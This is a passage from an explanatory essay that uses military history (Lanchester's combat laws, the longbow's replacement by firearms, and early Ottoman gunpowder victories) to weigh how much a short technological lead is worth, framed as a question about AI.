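# When early, crude military technologies gave lasting advantage, and what this implies for small leads in AI

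## What is a military lead, and how much is it worth?

A military lead is the time between one side getting a working technology and its rival getting a copy or an effective counter. Most new weapons are crude at first. They break down, armies have few of them, and they are in some ways worse than the weapons they will later replace. States have still raced to get them first, believing that even a brief monopoly could win a battle or a war, or decide who sets the terms afterwards. Some writers now expect a lead of a few months in artificial intelligence (AI) to bring similar advantages. Past military leads offer a way to test that expectation, since their outcomes are known.

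Most of the evidence comes from four cases. From the fifteenth century, European soldiers fought with slow, inaccurate handguns, although the English longbow was already an excellent weapon. In the late 1930s, Britain built a chain of coastal radar stations that could detect aircraft far out at sea but estimated their height and number poorly. In the summer of 1944, Germany and Britain put the first jet fighters into service, though the German engines wore out after a few dozen hours at most. In 1945, the United States built and dropped the first atomic bombs, four years before the Soviet Union tested one.

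### Kinds of lead and levels of outcome

A side can be ahead in time, in performance per weapon, or in the numbers it has fielded, where fielding means getting a technology into trained units in numbers large enough to matter. Being ahead in one of these doesn't guarantee being ahead in the others, though people often talk as if it did. An army may have a new gun three years before its neighbour, but the gun may shoot more slowly than the bow the army already has. An air force may have the fastest fighter in the world but only thirty of them. From here on, "lead" on its own means a lead in time, and the other two are called a "lead in performance" and a "lead in numbers".

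This distinction roughly matches one that the political scientist Stephen Biddle drew in a 2004 book on victory and defeat in battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises Biddle as sorting existing explanations of victory into numbers, technology and force employment, meaning the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses what it has. Biddle thought each explanation plausible but none proven, and historians still dispute how far technology determines outcomes. A lead in time, which is not on Biddle's list, is better understood as a chance to gain an advantage in all three, by improving the weapon, building more of it, and working out how to fight with it before the enemy can do the same.

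"Winning" also needs a careful definition. A technology can decide a battle, a war, or a lasting order, meaning who dominates whom for a generation or more after the fighting stops. A side can win one of these and lose the others. Hannibal destroyed a larger Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but Carthage lost the war fifteen years later, and Rome went on to rule the Mediterranean for centuries. A claim that a weapon was decisive therefore needs to specify what it decided. Here, a weapon is decisive if the outcome of a named battle, war or order would probably have been different without it. A weapon can kill a great many people and frighten everyone who faces it without meeting that standard.

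### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester, an English engineer writing in the first months of the First World War, gave the best-known answer to how much a better weapon is worth against a larger enemy. His *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) contrasts the sword fight, where one man ordinarily faces one opponent no matter how many others wait behind, with the firefight, where many men can shoot at the same target.

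Take the firefight first. Let A and B be the numbers of fighting units on the two sides. Let a be the rate at which one unit of side A knocks out units of side B, and b the rate at which one unit of side B knocks out units of side A. If everyone can see a target, and shifts to a new one when the old one falls, then each side loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

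dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so the left-hand sides are equal too: aA(dA/dt) = bB(dB/dt). Integrating gives

aA² − bB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. The gap between the two sides' strengths stays the same throughout the fight, so the side that starts weaker reaches zero first.

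Suppose 100 soldiers with a new rifle meet 300 soldiers with an old one. Let the old rifle have an effectiveness of 1 and the new rifle an effectiveness of a. The larger side has a strength of 300², or 90,000, and the smaller side has a strength of a × 100². These are equal when a is 9, so a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective just to match its opponent.

Now suppose the new rifle is four times as effective, which most armies would call a revolution. The 100 still all die, and about 224 of their 300 enemies survive (the square root of 90,000 − 40,000), compared with about 283 if the rifles were equal. The enemy still wins, but loses about 76 men instead of 17.

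Lanchester used an example to show why numbers matter so much. Suppose one man with a machine gun does as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine-gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 that dividing by sixteen would give. The enemy aims at each gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long. He does sixteen times the damage for a quarter of the time, which equals the work of four riflemen.

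New weapons also rarely reach everyone at once. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that under the square law, a force with mixed weapons fights as if every unit had the average effectiveness. Lanchester had proposed a different rule for mixed forces, which MacKay rejects. If one soldier in twenty carries a weapon nine times as effective as everyone else's, average effectiveness is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.4, and the army fights like one that is 18 percent larger and has only old weapons. That could be enough to win a close contest. To fight on even terms, a side outnumbered two to one would need to give the new weapon to three soldiers in eight, and a side outnumbered three to one would need to give it to everybody. How many weapons count as "useful numbers" therefore depends heavily on how close the fight would have been without them.

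The square law assumes aimed fire. If gunners instead fire blindly into an area that they know the enemy holds, a denser enemy gives them more to hit, and losses depend on the numbers of both sides:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b again makes the right-hand sides equal, and this time the constant is aA − bB. Under this linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, without squaring them, so a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as effective to match its opponent. The same formula covers hand-to-hand fighting, where only the men at the front can strike.

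A battle can pass from one law to the other while the weapons stay the same. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen at long range, with both sides spread out and nobody able to pick out individuals. The linear law applies, the gunners have a strength of 1,600 against 1,200, and the riflemen must lose if they stay where they are. If they rush forward until each gunner is a visible mark, the square law applies. Even if half of them fall on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000. The riflemen's best answer to the machine gun, in this model at least, is to run at it. (Lanchester published the example in October 1914, and the next four years were not kind to it.)

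MacKay added a case that favours the smaller side, in which a few very effective units fight a crowd of weak ones. The few find targets everywhere, but the crowd cannot all attack at once. Early on, the fight can roughly follow the linear law even though both sides are aiming. The square law returns as the crowd thins out, and the smaller side may still lose.

### How well the laws fit real battles

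So far this is algebra. The equations mostly don't describe real fighting, or at least nobody has shown that they do. Military planners have nonetheless built versions of them into combat simulations since the 1960s, and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, have applied them to drones.

The favourable evidence comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in February and March 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the number of American troops still in action on each day and judged the match good by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the exercise with modern computing and found a best square-law fit with an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This result is not conclusive, because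 other formulas also fit the same data well. The linear law scored 0.903, a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.941, and a wide range of in-between formulas scored above 0.99.

This test is easy to pass for two reasons. First, no daily record of Japanese losses exists, only a starting strength of 21,500 and a final strength close to zero, so the analyst can choose whichever Japanese curve makes the American one fit. Second, the number of American troops still in action is a running total that changes smoothly apart from two known reinforcements, so many curves will fit it closely. When Stymfal calculated the American loss rate per Japanese soldier for each day, it fluctuated and drifted downward, although Lanchester's equations treat it as constant.

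Lanchester's laws fit larger samples of battles less well. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain 1977) compares 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 with an earlier study by D. Willard of land battles between 1618 and 1905. Willard estimated a single exponent, which should be 0 if the square law holds, 1 if the linear law holds, and somewhere in between if battles mix the two. The estimates ranged from −0.27 to −0.87 for Willard's battles, and the estimate for Fain's was −0.594. Taken literally, a negative exponent means that troops become deadlier as they take casualties, which is implausible. The ratio of forces did not predict the winner well in either collection.

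Fain then replaced headcounts with a score that allowed for factors such as terrain, the defender's posture, training and morale. The exponent moved to 0.466, inside the permitted range, but the correlation was only about 0.3, which leaves roughly nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Fain concluded that tactics matter a good deal and that analysts had neglected them in favour of hardware.

Kursk and the Ardennes, the two best-documented large land battles of the Second World War, have not settled the matter either. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others. R. D. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejected both the square and the linear law for the Ardennes. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester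 Model* (2025) reports that the square law predicted losses at Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, less accurately than their average did.

Lanchester thought the square law held on land only "broadly, if imperfectly", because troops dig in and hide, and he expected a much better match at sea and in the air. But the evidence from air combat is also mixed. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted daily losses from August to October 1940. British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, close to the power of 1 that the square law requires. German losses also rose with the number of German sorties, to the power 0.9, but the square law ties them to the number of British sorties.

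Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, which compiles combat data, has drawn the harshest conclusion. The institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against land combat, including Fain's, and counts none that established the square law. The institute is not a disinterested judge, because it supplied the data for all nine tests, but other researchers ran eight of them without its involvement.

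What the failures have in common is that armies do not fight in one continuous firefight, and on any given day a large part of any army is not shooting at anybody. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) found that the equations fitted considerably better after dropping every unit that was not actually fighting, and that the linear law fitted best. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) similarly found that getting units into action mattered more than having them in the American Civil War. The ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged, so a side that got twice as many men into action as its enemy suffered about half the enemy's losses.

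For these reasons, the laws can't be used to forecast a battle, but they can provide a rough check on claims about wonder weapons. If a small force with a new weapon beat one three times its size, then either the weapon was between three and nine times as effective as the enemy's, most of the larger force never got to fight, or something else, such as surprise, ground or leadership, explains the victory. Each of these explanations can be checked against the record of the battle.

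### The arithmetic of time

Lanchester's equations start with the first shot, when both sides turn up with whatever they have. A lead in time does its work before that, in the months when one side is building and training and the other has not yet caught up. Those months run out. Let L be the lead, F the time it takes to field useful numbers, and E the time it takes to turn their use into the outcome in question. A lead can decide the outcome only if

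L > F + E

This inequality is a bookkeeping aid made for this text, not an established law, and no one has tested it as one. It states a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because a side that satisfies it can still lose for other reasons. The end of L is also often blurred, because a rival with its first working copy still has to field it, so the advantage fades over a period. Using the inequality avoids the mistake of comparing L with zero, as if any lead must be worth something.

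Suppose a state has a working model of a new gun, and its rival will need 30 months to come up with an answer. Factories and training (F) take 18 months, which leaves 12 months of real advantage. If the state wants to win one battle, and the campaign leading to it (E) lasts a month, F + E is 19 months and the lead is long enough. If it wants to win a war that needs 20 months of fighting, F + E is 38 months and the lead is eight months too short. The state could fix this by inventing the gun nine months earlier, which would lengthen the lead to 39 months, or by getting the gun to the troops nine months faster, which would cut F + E to 29. The two are worth exactly the same, since each leaves one month to spare.

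A lasting order is even harder to achieve. If it depends on continued possession of the weapon, E is decades long, and a 30-month lead is too short. One way around this is for the leader to use a short advantage to gain something that outlasts it, such as territory, a treaty or the destruction of the rival's means of catching up. Then E is only the time needed to secure that gain. Anyone who claims that a brief lead produced a lasting order needs to explain what the leader gained and why it held after the rival caught up.

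The three quantities also affect one another. Rivals often begin serious work on an answer only when they meet the weapon in the field. Suppose they need R months from that first meeting. If the leader waits until it has useful numbers before using any of the weapons, the lead ends at F + R, and the condition L > F + E reduces to R > E. Fielding time no longer matters, and the leader only needs to achieve the outcome before the enemy has an answer. If the leader instead uses the first few weapons, say, six months before it has useful numbers, it gains very little and the enemy starts work six months sooner, so R must exceed E + 6.

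Crude weapons improve through use, and commanders learn what they are good for by trying them out. Holding a weapon back to preserve surprise means giving up that learning. Whether to do so depends on how fast the enemy can respond, which the side with the lead usually has to guess.

### The selection problem

People remember new weapons that won famous victories, because books, films and museums cover them, better than weapons that arrived first but changed nothing, which get little attention outside specialist journals. Anyone who lists historical leads from memory will therefore overestimate how much a lead is worth.

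The distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 new weapons gave their owners a head start and that 10 of them decided a war. Suppose also that popular histories cover 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Someone who read those histories would read about 18 weapons, half of which were decisive, even though only one in ten of the original 100 was.

People may also see a new weapon as decisive when the side that had it would have won anyway, if they don't ask how the war would have gone without it. This mistake is easy to make because rich, well-organised states tend both to get new weapons early and to win wars.

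Quantitative data help only partly, because some kinds of battle leave poor records. MacKay noted that Lanchester's square law describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, during which accurate daily figures are hard to collect. Good figures more likely describe a series of separate small engagements. This may explain some of the poor fit between Lanchester's laws and history, though we can't tell how much.

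The four main cases (guns, radar, jets and atomic bombs) are all famous, so they are subject to selection bias. Ironclad warships, breech-loading rifles, poison gas and tanks can serve as a check on them, but they are also well known. We therefore can't use the share of successes among these eight weapons to estimate the odds that the next lead will succeed. Comparing the weapons with one another is safer. Since all eight are famous, fame can't explain why two leads of similar length ended differently, but fielding time, the speed of the enemy's response or the closeness of the contest might.

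## Why did guns take so long to replace the longbow?

English soldiers took a few small guns to the Battle of Crécy in 1346, where their archers defeated a larger French army. In 1595 Elizabeth I's Privy Council ordered the trained bands, the part of the county militia that drilled, to replace their bows with firearms. English commanders could choose either weapon during the 249 years in between, and for most of that time they preferred the bow. The warship *Mary Rose*, which sank in 1545, carried cannon, a few handguns and well over a hundred longbows.

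Having guns first didn't matter much in these years, because hardly any army had them long before its rivals. French forces also had some by the 1340s, and gunners sold their skills across borders. Guns were slow to replace the longbow because it took a long time to turn a working gun into a weapon worth giving to thousands of infantrymen. The longbow is a more interesting example of a lead, since England's neighbours suffered from it for about a century without copying it on any lasting scale.

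### What each weapon could do

The earliest hand-gun was a short metal tube on a pole, which the soldier fired by touching something hot to the powder. The arquebus, common by 1500, had a trigger that lowered a burning cord (the match) onto the powder, so the soldier could aim while firing. English writers called one standard version the caliver. The musket was a heavier arquebus, which soldiers usually fired from a forked rest.

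Men who knew these weapons compared them in detail. In 1590, Sir John Smythe wrote at length in favour of the bow in *Certain Discourses*, and Sir Roger Williams, a veteran of the wars in the Low Countries, argued for the musket in a chapter that Bow vs. Musket's *Sir Roger William's Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (2015) reprints. There are also good measurements for the guns. The provincial armoury at Graz, in Austria, test-fired old guns from its collection in 1988–89, and Krenn, Kalaus and Hall report the results in *Material Culture and Military History* (1995). The table's gun energies come from those tests, and most of its other figures come from Smythe and Williams.

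| Weapon | Rate of fire | Useful range | Energy at launch (joules) | In rain | Cost and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | Four or five shots to an arquebus's one | Weak beyond about 240 yards | About 100–150 | Usable | Cheap; years of practice |
| Crossbow | Slower than the longbow, faster than a gun | Similar to the longbow | Similar, more for the heaviest | Usable, though wet strings slacken | More than twice the price of a gun; regular practice |
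| Hand-gun | Very slow | Short | Varied with the powder | Useless | Cheap; little practice |
| Arquebus | One | 10–40 paces (Smythe); 200–240 yards (his opponents) | About 1,000–1,800 | Useless | Less than half the price of a crossbow; training disputed |
| Musket | One, or fewer | 160–200 yards (Smythe); 600 yards (Williams) | About 2,500 and up | Useless | Dearer than an arquebus; training disputed |

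The Graz armoury chose sixteen guns, mostly ordinary military ones, the oldest made in 1571 and the newest after 1750. It rejected two as unsafe and sent the other fourteen to an Austrian army range, where technicians fired them 325 times. They clamped each gun in a frame, aimed it, loaded it with modern black powder and set it off electrically. The results therefore show how well the guns performed without a tired man aiming and firing them.

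The guns hit much harder than any bow. Their muzzle energies ran from about 1,000 to about 7,000 joules, while modern archers using copies of heavy English war bows usually give an arrow 100 to 150 joules. The gun's advantage against plate was somewhat smaller than that ratio, because a pointed arrowhead needs less energy than a round ball to pierce the same plate. But good plate could stop arrows. In 2019 a team led by the English weapon maker Tod Todeschini used a bow with a 160-pound draw to shoot at a copy of a breastplate from around the time of Agincourt (1415) from about 25 metres, and no arrow went through it. Faces, limbs and horses had less protection, as did soldiers who could not afford good armour.

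One of the weakest guns tested at Graz, a pistol from about 1620, put a ball through a piece of sixteenth-century horse armour nearly 3 millimetres thick from 8.5 metres away. The ball stopped in the linen behind the plate, and the testers thought a man wearing the plate would have suffered only bruises. But even Smythe conceded that "no armours wearable" could resist musket bullets.

In a table by Krenn and colleagues, a musket made in Augsburg in about 1595 fired its ball at 456 metres per second, and the ball was still travelling at 394 metres per second at 30 metres and 287 at 100 metres. Since energy depends on the square of speed, the ball kept about 75 percent of its energy at 30 metres and 40 percent at 100. At 100 metres it had over 1,200 joules, about ten times the energy of a heavy arrow leaving the string. Krenn and colleagues concluded that early bullets lost most of their energy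 within 30 to 50 metres, but the speeds in their table fall more slowly than that.

Accuracy is harder to judge. At 100 metres, most of the long guns hit a target the size of a standing man about half the time. The worst hit it a third of the time, and the best, an eighteenth-century rifle, 83 percent of the time. That is poor for shooting at one man, and Krenn and colleagues call the guns extremely inaccurate, but soldiers mostly shot at formations. The testers gave up on one gun because it scattered its shots so badly, but none of the others spread them more than about 1.2 metres from side to side. At 100 metres, a clamped gun would therefore hardly ever have missed a company of pikemen.

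Men holding the guns missed all the time. In eighteenth-century trials that Krenn and colleagues cite, infantry fired at a target 30 metres wide and 2 metres high, and 40 percent of the shots missed at only 75 metres. Smythe described how this happened with sixteenth-century weapons. The ball was smaller than the bore and rolled out if the soldier dipped the muzzle. Soldiers in a hurry guessed the charge, left out the wadding and did not aim. After seven or eight quick shots the barrel grew dangerously hot. Smythe claimed that in long skirmishes, with thousands of bullets flying at a hundred yards or less, the two sides together often lost fewer than thirty men killed and hurt. (Fast loaders, in his view, were better suited to scaring crows.)

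Archers also could not keep up their speed for long, which the table leaves out. English archers usually carried arrows in sheaves of 24, which a man shooting fast would use up in a few minutes. The French soldier Fourquevaux, quoted in Will's Commonplace Book's *Fourquevaux on Bows and Crossbows* (2012), thought bows and crossbows quicker and surer than the arquebus, and would have ranked them above it if their users could have carried ammunition as easily. Williams likewise complained that arrows were harder to find on campaign than powder.

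### The Elizabethan argument

Williams wrote that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 bowmen, because he thought few bowmen could shoot well. Out of 5,000, he said, fewer than 1,000 could "shoot strong shoots", and after three or four months in the field scarcely 500 could. At those rates, his 1,500 bowmen would include about 300 good archers at the start of a campaign and 150 by the end. If all 1,500 were effective, his preference would imply, under Lanchester's square law, that the musket was at least nine times as effective as the bow. With only 150 to 300 useful archers on the other side, he could prefer the musketeers without believing that the musket was a much better weapon than the bow.

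Smythe, by contrast, compared the gun with an archer who was "well chosen, and sound of limbs". The two men disagreed about a good deal, including range, but on this point both could have been right. The gun could be worse than a bow in strong hands and still be better than a bow in the hands of the archers an English army actually had by autumn. Sixteen years earlier, in the dialogue reprinted in Bow vs. Musket's *Barnabe Rich- A right exelent and pleasaunt dialogue, 1574* (2015), Rich had already doubted how many archers could still shoot strongly after a week in the field.

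Williams also complained that an archer had to step out of cover to shoot, while a musketeer could fire through a small hole in a trench wall. Horsemen in good armour had little to fear from arrows, though their horses were still vulnerable. He explained that the bow had been so good in the old wars because England's enemies had crossbows, and "none could compare with us for shot". By the time he wrote, those enemies had muskets, which had ended England's lead.

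The most thorough attack on the bow came from Humfrey Barwick, another veteran, in *A breefe discourse* (about 1592), which its catalogue entry describes as partly a reply to Smythe and Williams. Bow vs. Musket's *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015) summarises his argument that the musket beat the longbow in range, accuracy and killing power. Barwick is hard to dismiss because he had used both weapons for years.

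Smythe relied heavily on old victories, and his recent examples were weaker. Several came from the English rebellions of 1549. Bow vs. Musket's *John Smythe on Archers at Kett's Rebellion and the Prayer Book Rebellion* (2016) checks these against the chronicles, which include cases of men only slightly hurt by arrows. The blog openly favors the gun, but the check is fair. Smythe was still drilling archers in Essex in 1596, a year after the Privy Council's order. In 1598 Robert Barret, another military writer, had a captain answer a gentleman who admired the old archers with "then was then, and now is now", in a passage reproduced in Bow vs. Musket's *Robert Barret* (2015).

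### Why the archers gave way

Historians have continued this debate. Esper (1965), in *The Replacement of the Longbow by Firearms in the English Army*, argued that the English dropped a better weapon because they had stopped practising with it. *The Medieval English Longbow*, a thesis, takes much the same view and stresses that a good archer needed a lifetime of practice. Williams's figures fit this explanation well. However, Esper's treatment of Barwick is hard to trust, because *Bow vs. Musket* accuses Esper of falsely reporting that Barwick claimed the arquebus was accurate only out to 8 or 10 yards.

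A decline in English archery also can't explain why continental armies that had never relied on longbowmen replaced the crossbow with the arquebus. Crossbowmen could draw the string with a hook or a winch, so a loss of strength wasn't the reason. It is also unclear whether English archery declined before the shift to guns began. Young men may have stopped practising because they could see that soldiers with guns were getting the work.

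Another common explanation is that gunners were cheaper and quicker to train. Bert Hall, who wrote the historical half of the Graz article, thought guns had spread partly because they cost less than half as much as a crossbow and took little training. *What Can be Learned from the Landeszeughaus* (2007) agrees that sixteenth-century matchlocks were cheap and easy to use, though slow to get ready. But Bow vs. Musket's *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017) points out that no Elizabethan writer made this argument. Thomas Kellie, who wanted to keep the bow, argued the opposite, saying that a clumsy musketeer, unlike a clumsy archer, could injure himself and the men around him.

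Both sides of this dispute conflate skill with strength. A musketeer had to learn a complicated and dangerous drill but could then perform it even when hungry or ill, whereas an archer had to be strong every day of the campaign. Williams and Rich insisted on this point, and it is better documented than any claim about how many weeks it took to train a recruit.

The historian Gervase Phillips has put more weight on how armies fought. By the middle of the sixteenth century, continental infantry combined blocks of pikemen, who kept cavalry away, with gunners who shot from the edges and ran back under the pikes when cavalry attacked. English governments hired foreign troops who fought this way and then wanted their own men to do the same. Smythe partly supports this account. He thought a thousand good cavalry could break three thousand of the best musketeers in the open if no pikes or rough ground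 protected them. So a gun was worth much more to an army that had already reorganised around the pike than to one that had not.

Armour is the remaining explanation, and probably the most important one for the musket. According to Smythe, the Duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army in the Low Countries, increased his musketeers because so many horsemen and officers there wore armour that could stop an arquebus ball. Gunsmiths could respond to thicker armour with a heavier barrel and a bigger charge, but bowyers could not usefully make a bow stronger than an archer could draw. The heaviest weapon at Graz weighed 18 kilograms and had seven times the muzzle energy of the weakest musket.

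Hall objected that the Graz guns showed no important ballistic improvement from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, and that improvements in guns therefore could not explain their spread. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the oldest gun in the sample dates from 1571, when most of Europe had already switched to guns. The tests missed the earlier improvement that mattered, from the tube on a pole to the musket. Early guns did at least work. *The Ho Experiments* (2002), by the Medieval Gunpowder Research Group, describes successful firings of a replica of the small Loshult gun with two fourteenth-century powder recipes.

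Armour and pike tactics explain why armies across Europe adopted firearms, but not why England did so late. England held out because its archery was strong and a source of pride. The decline of English archery helps explain why that resistance ended in the 1590s.

### Why nobody copied the longbow

In the fourteenth century the English had the better missile weapon. Allen and Leeson (2015) consider the crossbow inferior to the longbow, and in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* they ask why France and Scotland kept using it when outnumbered English armies kept beating them between 1332 and 1428. The longbow was no secret, since it was a shaped stick and thousands of Frenchmen had seen one in use.

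Allen and Leeson argue that a ruler choosing a weapon has to consider enemies at home as well as abroad. Longbows are cheap and easy to make, and an army of longbowmen requires training a large part of the population, so a rebellious noble can raise archers too. Crossbows are less help to a rebel because they are more expensive and harder to make, and a ruler can rely on fewer men who know how to use them. In this model, the ruler adopts the longbow only if the extra safety from foreign armies outweighs the extra danger of revolt, and that danger is too great where nobles are already close to rebellion. Allen and Leeson test the idea against evidence on political stability, relative wealth and reliance on each weapon, across countries and over time, and conclude that only England was stable enough to take the risk.

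The best evidence for the model's mechanism comes from France. The chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins wrote that under Charles VI, who came to the throne in 1380, Frenchmen became so good at archery that the nobles grew afraid of them, and the king told them to stop. Half a century later, when the crown was much stronger, Charles VII ordered each parish to maintain an archer. This timing roughly matches what the model predicts.

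The weak point in Allen and Leeson's argument is England's supposed stability. Its nobles deposed Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399, and English archers fought on both sides of the Wars of the Roses, a struggle for the crown that began in 1455. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016) adds that the crown had already required archery in 1252, also an unsettled time. Allen and Leeson could reply that the important decisions were made during Edward III's long and fairly secure reign, and that the later civil wars show rulers were right to worry. But Scotland's parliament ordered men to practise archery in 1424, which a government afraid of archers would be unlikely to do.

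Fear of armed subjects does not by itself explain why France kept out the longbow but not the arquebus. Firearms were also cheap, and French kings bought them in quantity before and during decades of civil war. Perhaps a government could control gunpowder more easily than wood, or did not have to make every village practise for years with guns. Either explanation may be right, but both change the theory from one about cheap weapons to one about supply or training.

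Fear of revolt was probably one of several obstacles to French adoption of the longbow. Lüken (2020), in *On Philistines and Eagle Bashers*, describes how medieval German towns relied on crossbows for defense and turned the necessary practice into shooting contests. A French town with walls to defend and a crossbow guild to defend them had no pressing reason to change. English kings, however, needed field armies for service abroad. *English military revolution* (2020) credits Edward III with a system of volunteer companies that served under contract for regular pay, and contrasts it with the class-conscious armies of France. A French king who bought 5,000 longbows would still have lacked the archers to use them and the captains to lead those archers.

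### Great victories and a lost war

The longbow alone can't explain the English victory at Halidon Hill in 1333. Allen and Leeson open with this battle, where they say that 8,000 English beat 15,000 Scots and lost only 14 men. Under the square law, that result would require each Englishman to be about 1,000 times as effective as each Scot, and no bow gives that much advantage. Even if the chronicler exaggerated, most of the Scots can't have got into the fight at all. They were climbing a hill under arrows, towards men-at-arms waiting at the top.

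Agincourt presents the same difficulty with worse numbers. Modern estimates of the French advantage run from about four to three up to four to one, so under the square law the English would have needed to be anywhere from 1.8 to 16 times as effective. The French also advanced on foot through deep mud into a narrowing space, where those behind pushed into those in front. Kelly DeVries's *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (1997) challenged the belief that the longbow alone won such battles, arguing that archery mainly disordered enemy attacks and provoked mistakes. Rogers's *The Efficacy of the English Longbow* (1998) replied that the evidence, when re-examined, supports the older view that the bow was deadly. The two views differ little for present purposes. English archers needed the enemy to come to them, and when the enemy did, the archers probably decided the battle.

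English archers could not decide the war by winning battles, because the French could refuse to fight them. After the English captured King John at Poitiers in 1356, a treaty of 1360 gave Edward III about a third of France. John's son Charles V then avoided large battles, retook towns one at a time, and had recovered most of the lost land by 1380. Agincourt did not decide the war either. Henry V spent years afterward besieging Norman towns, won recognition in 1420 as heir to the French throne, and died two years later. In 1429, at Patay, French cavalry reached the English archers before they had finished setting up their defensive stakes, and rode them down.

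The English lead, L in the previous section's notation, lasted about a century, much longer than any battle or campaign needed. But E, the time needed to turn success into the desired outcome, was longer still, because ruling France meant holding hundreds of walled towns in a country with several times England's population. The most lasting gain was a single town, Calais, which Edward III took in 1347 after a siege of almost a year. England kept it until 1558, which shows that a temporary advantage can win something that outlasts it.

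Gunpowder helped the French most at sieges, where the bow had helped the English least. In 1449 Charles VII invaded Normandy with a large train of artillery under the brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau. Many towns surrendered once the guns were in place, and some surrendered before then. The whole duchy fell in little more than a year. At Formigny, in 1450, two small French cannon shot at English archers from beyond effective bow range until the archers left their position to capture the guns. More French troops then arrived and destroyed the English army.

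The battle of Castillon, near Bordeaux, ended the Hundred Years' War in July 1453. Jean Bureau was besieging the town from a fortified camp with, by the usual account, about 300 guns, many of them small. John Talbot, the English commander, seems to have believed that the French were leaving, and he attacked before all of his men had arrived. This time the English were charging a prepared position full of missile weapons. The guns fired into the packed attackers at close range, Breton horsemen hit them from the side, and Talbot was killed. Bordeaux surrendered in October.

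Artillery probably decided that battle, but the case that it decided the war is weaker, since England had already lost Normandy and could barely pay its troops. According to Reviews in History, the historian Michael Hicks regards Henry VI's war in France as unwinnable anyway. England also had cannon, and Henry V had used them at Harfleur in 1415. France's lead was in numbers and organisation. By 1450 it had more cannon, a tax system that paid for them, and officials who could get them to the right town.

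Early guns gave their owners very little advantage at Crécy, but a great deal at sieges about a century later. Hand-held guns took longer to give an advantage. At Cerignola in southern Italy, in 1503, Spanish arquebusiers behind a ditch shot down French cavalry and Swiss pikemen, much as English archers had shot down French cavalry in earlier wars. Within a generation, the French had plenty of arquebusiers too. Inside Europe, constant war spread each improvement before its owners could benefit from it for long, and the most one-sided contests were against opponents who had no guns.

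## Where did crude firearms win quickly, and how long did the advantage last?

The clearest cases of guns used against armies with few or none are three sixteenth-century battles and a series of raids in nineteenth-century New Zealand. Estimates of army size for the battles vary widely.

| Contest | Side with more guns | Side with few or none | Result | Time until the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
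| Chaldiran, 1514 | Ottomans: 60,000–100,000 men, at least 100 cannon, many handguns | Safavids: 40,000–80,000 men, mostly cavalry | Ottomans gain eastern Anatolia | 2–7 years to raise musketeers, about 90 to match the Ottomans in the field |
| Marj Dabiq, 1516 | Ottomans: about 60,000 men, cannon and handguns | Mamluks: perhaps 20,000–80,000 men, mostly cavalry | Ottomans gain Syria, then Egypt | Never; the Mamluk state fell within months |
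| Tondibi, 1591 | Morocco: about 4,000 men, over half with arquebuses | Songhai: perhaps 30,000–40,000 men | Songhai empire collapses | Never in Songhai's lifetime |
| Tāmaki, 1821 | Ngāpuhi: 2,000 men, 1,000 muskets | Ngāti Pāoa: about 100 muskets | Ngāpuhi storm two forts | 7–10 years |

### Three battles against cavalry empires

The Safavids, who ruled Iran, had known about guns for some forty years before the Battle of Chaldiran. Shah Ismail I fought without them because his power rested on tribal horsemen. The Ottoman sultan, Selim I, put his cannon and musketeers behind a line of carts, and the Safavid cavalry could not break through. Selim then took the Safavid capital, Tabriz, but had to leave because his soldiers refused to spend the winter there.

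Ismail ordered a corps of musketeers in 1516 and had perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 of them by 1521. His successors still lost repeatedly to the Ottomans, and in 1578 one of their armies was short of artillery again. Shah Abbas I did not beat a larger Ottoman army until 1605, when he won at Sufiyan with reorganised forces. The Safavids needed less than a decade to copy the weapon, but most of a century to use it as well as the Ottomans did. Most of eastern Anatolia stayed Ottoman throughout.

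The Mamluks, a caste of soldiers who ruled Egypt and Syria, also had cannon, but kept them mainly for sieges. The historian David Ayalon blamed their pride as horsemen, which led them to think handguns beneath them. They lost at Marj Dabiq partly because of Ottoman guns, but also because the governor of Aleppo deserted with part of the army and the elderly sultan died during the battle. Five months later the next sultan dug in outside Cairo with as many cannon as he could find, but Selim marched around them. The Ottomans then did not need to keep their lead in firearms for long, because they had conquered the state that might have caught up. Egypt remained at least nominally Ottoman until 1914.

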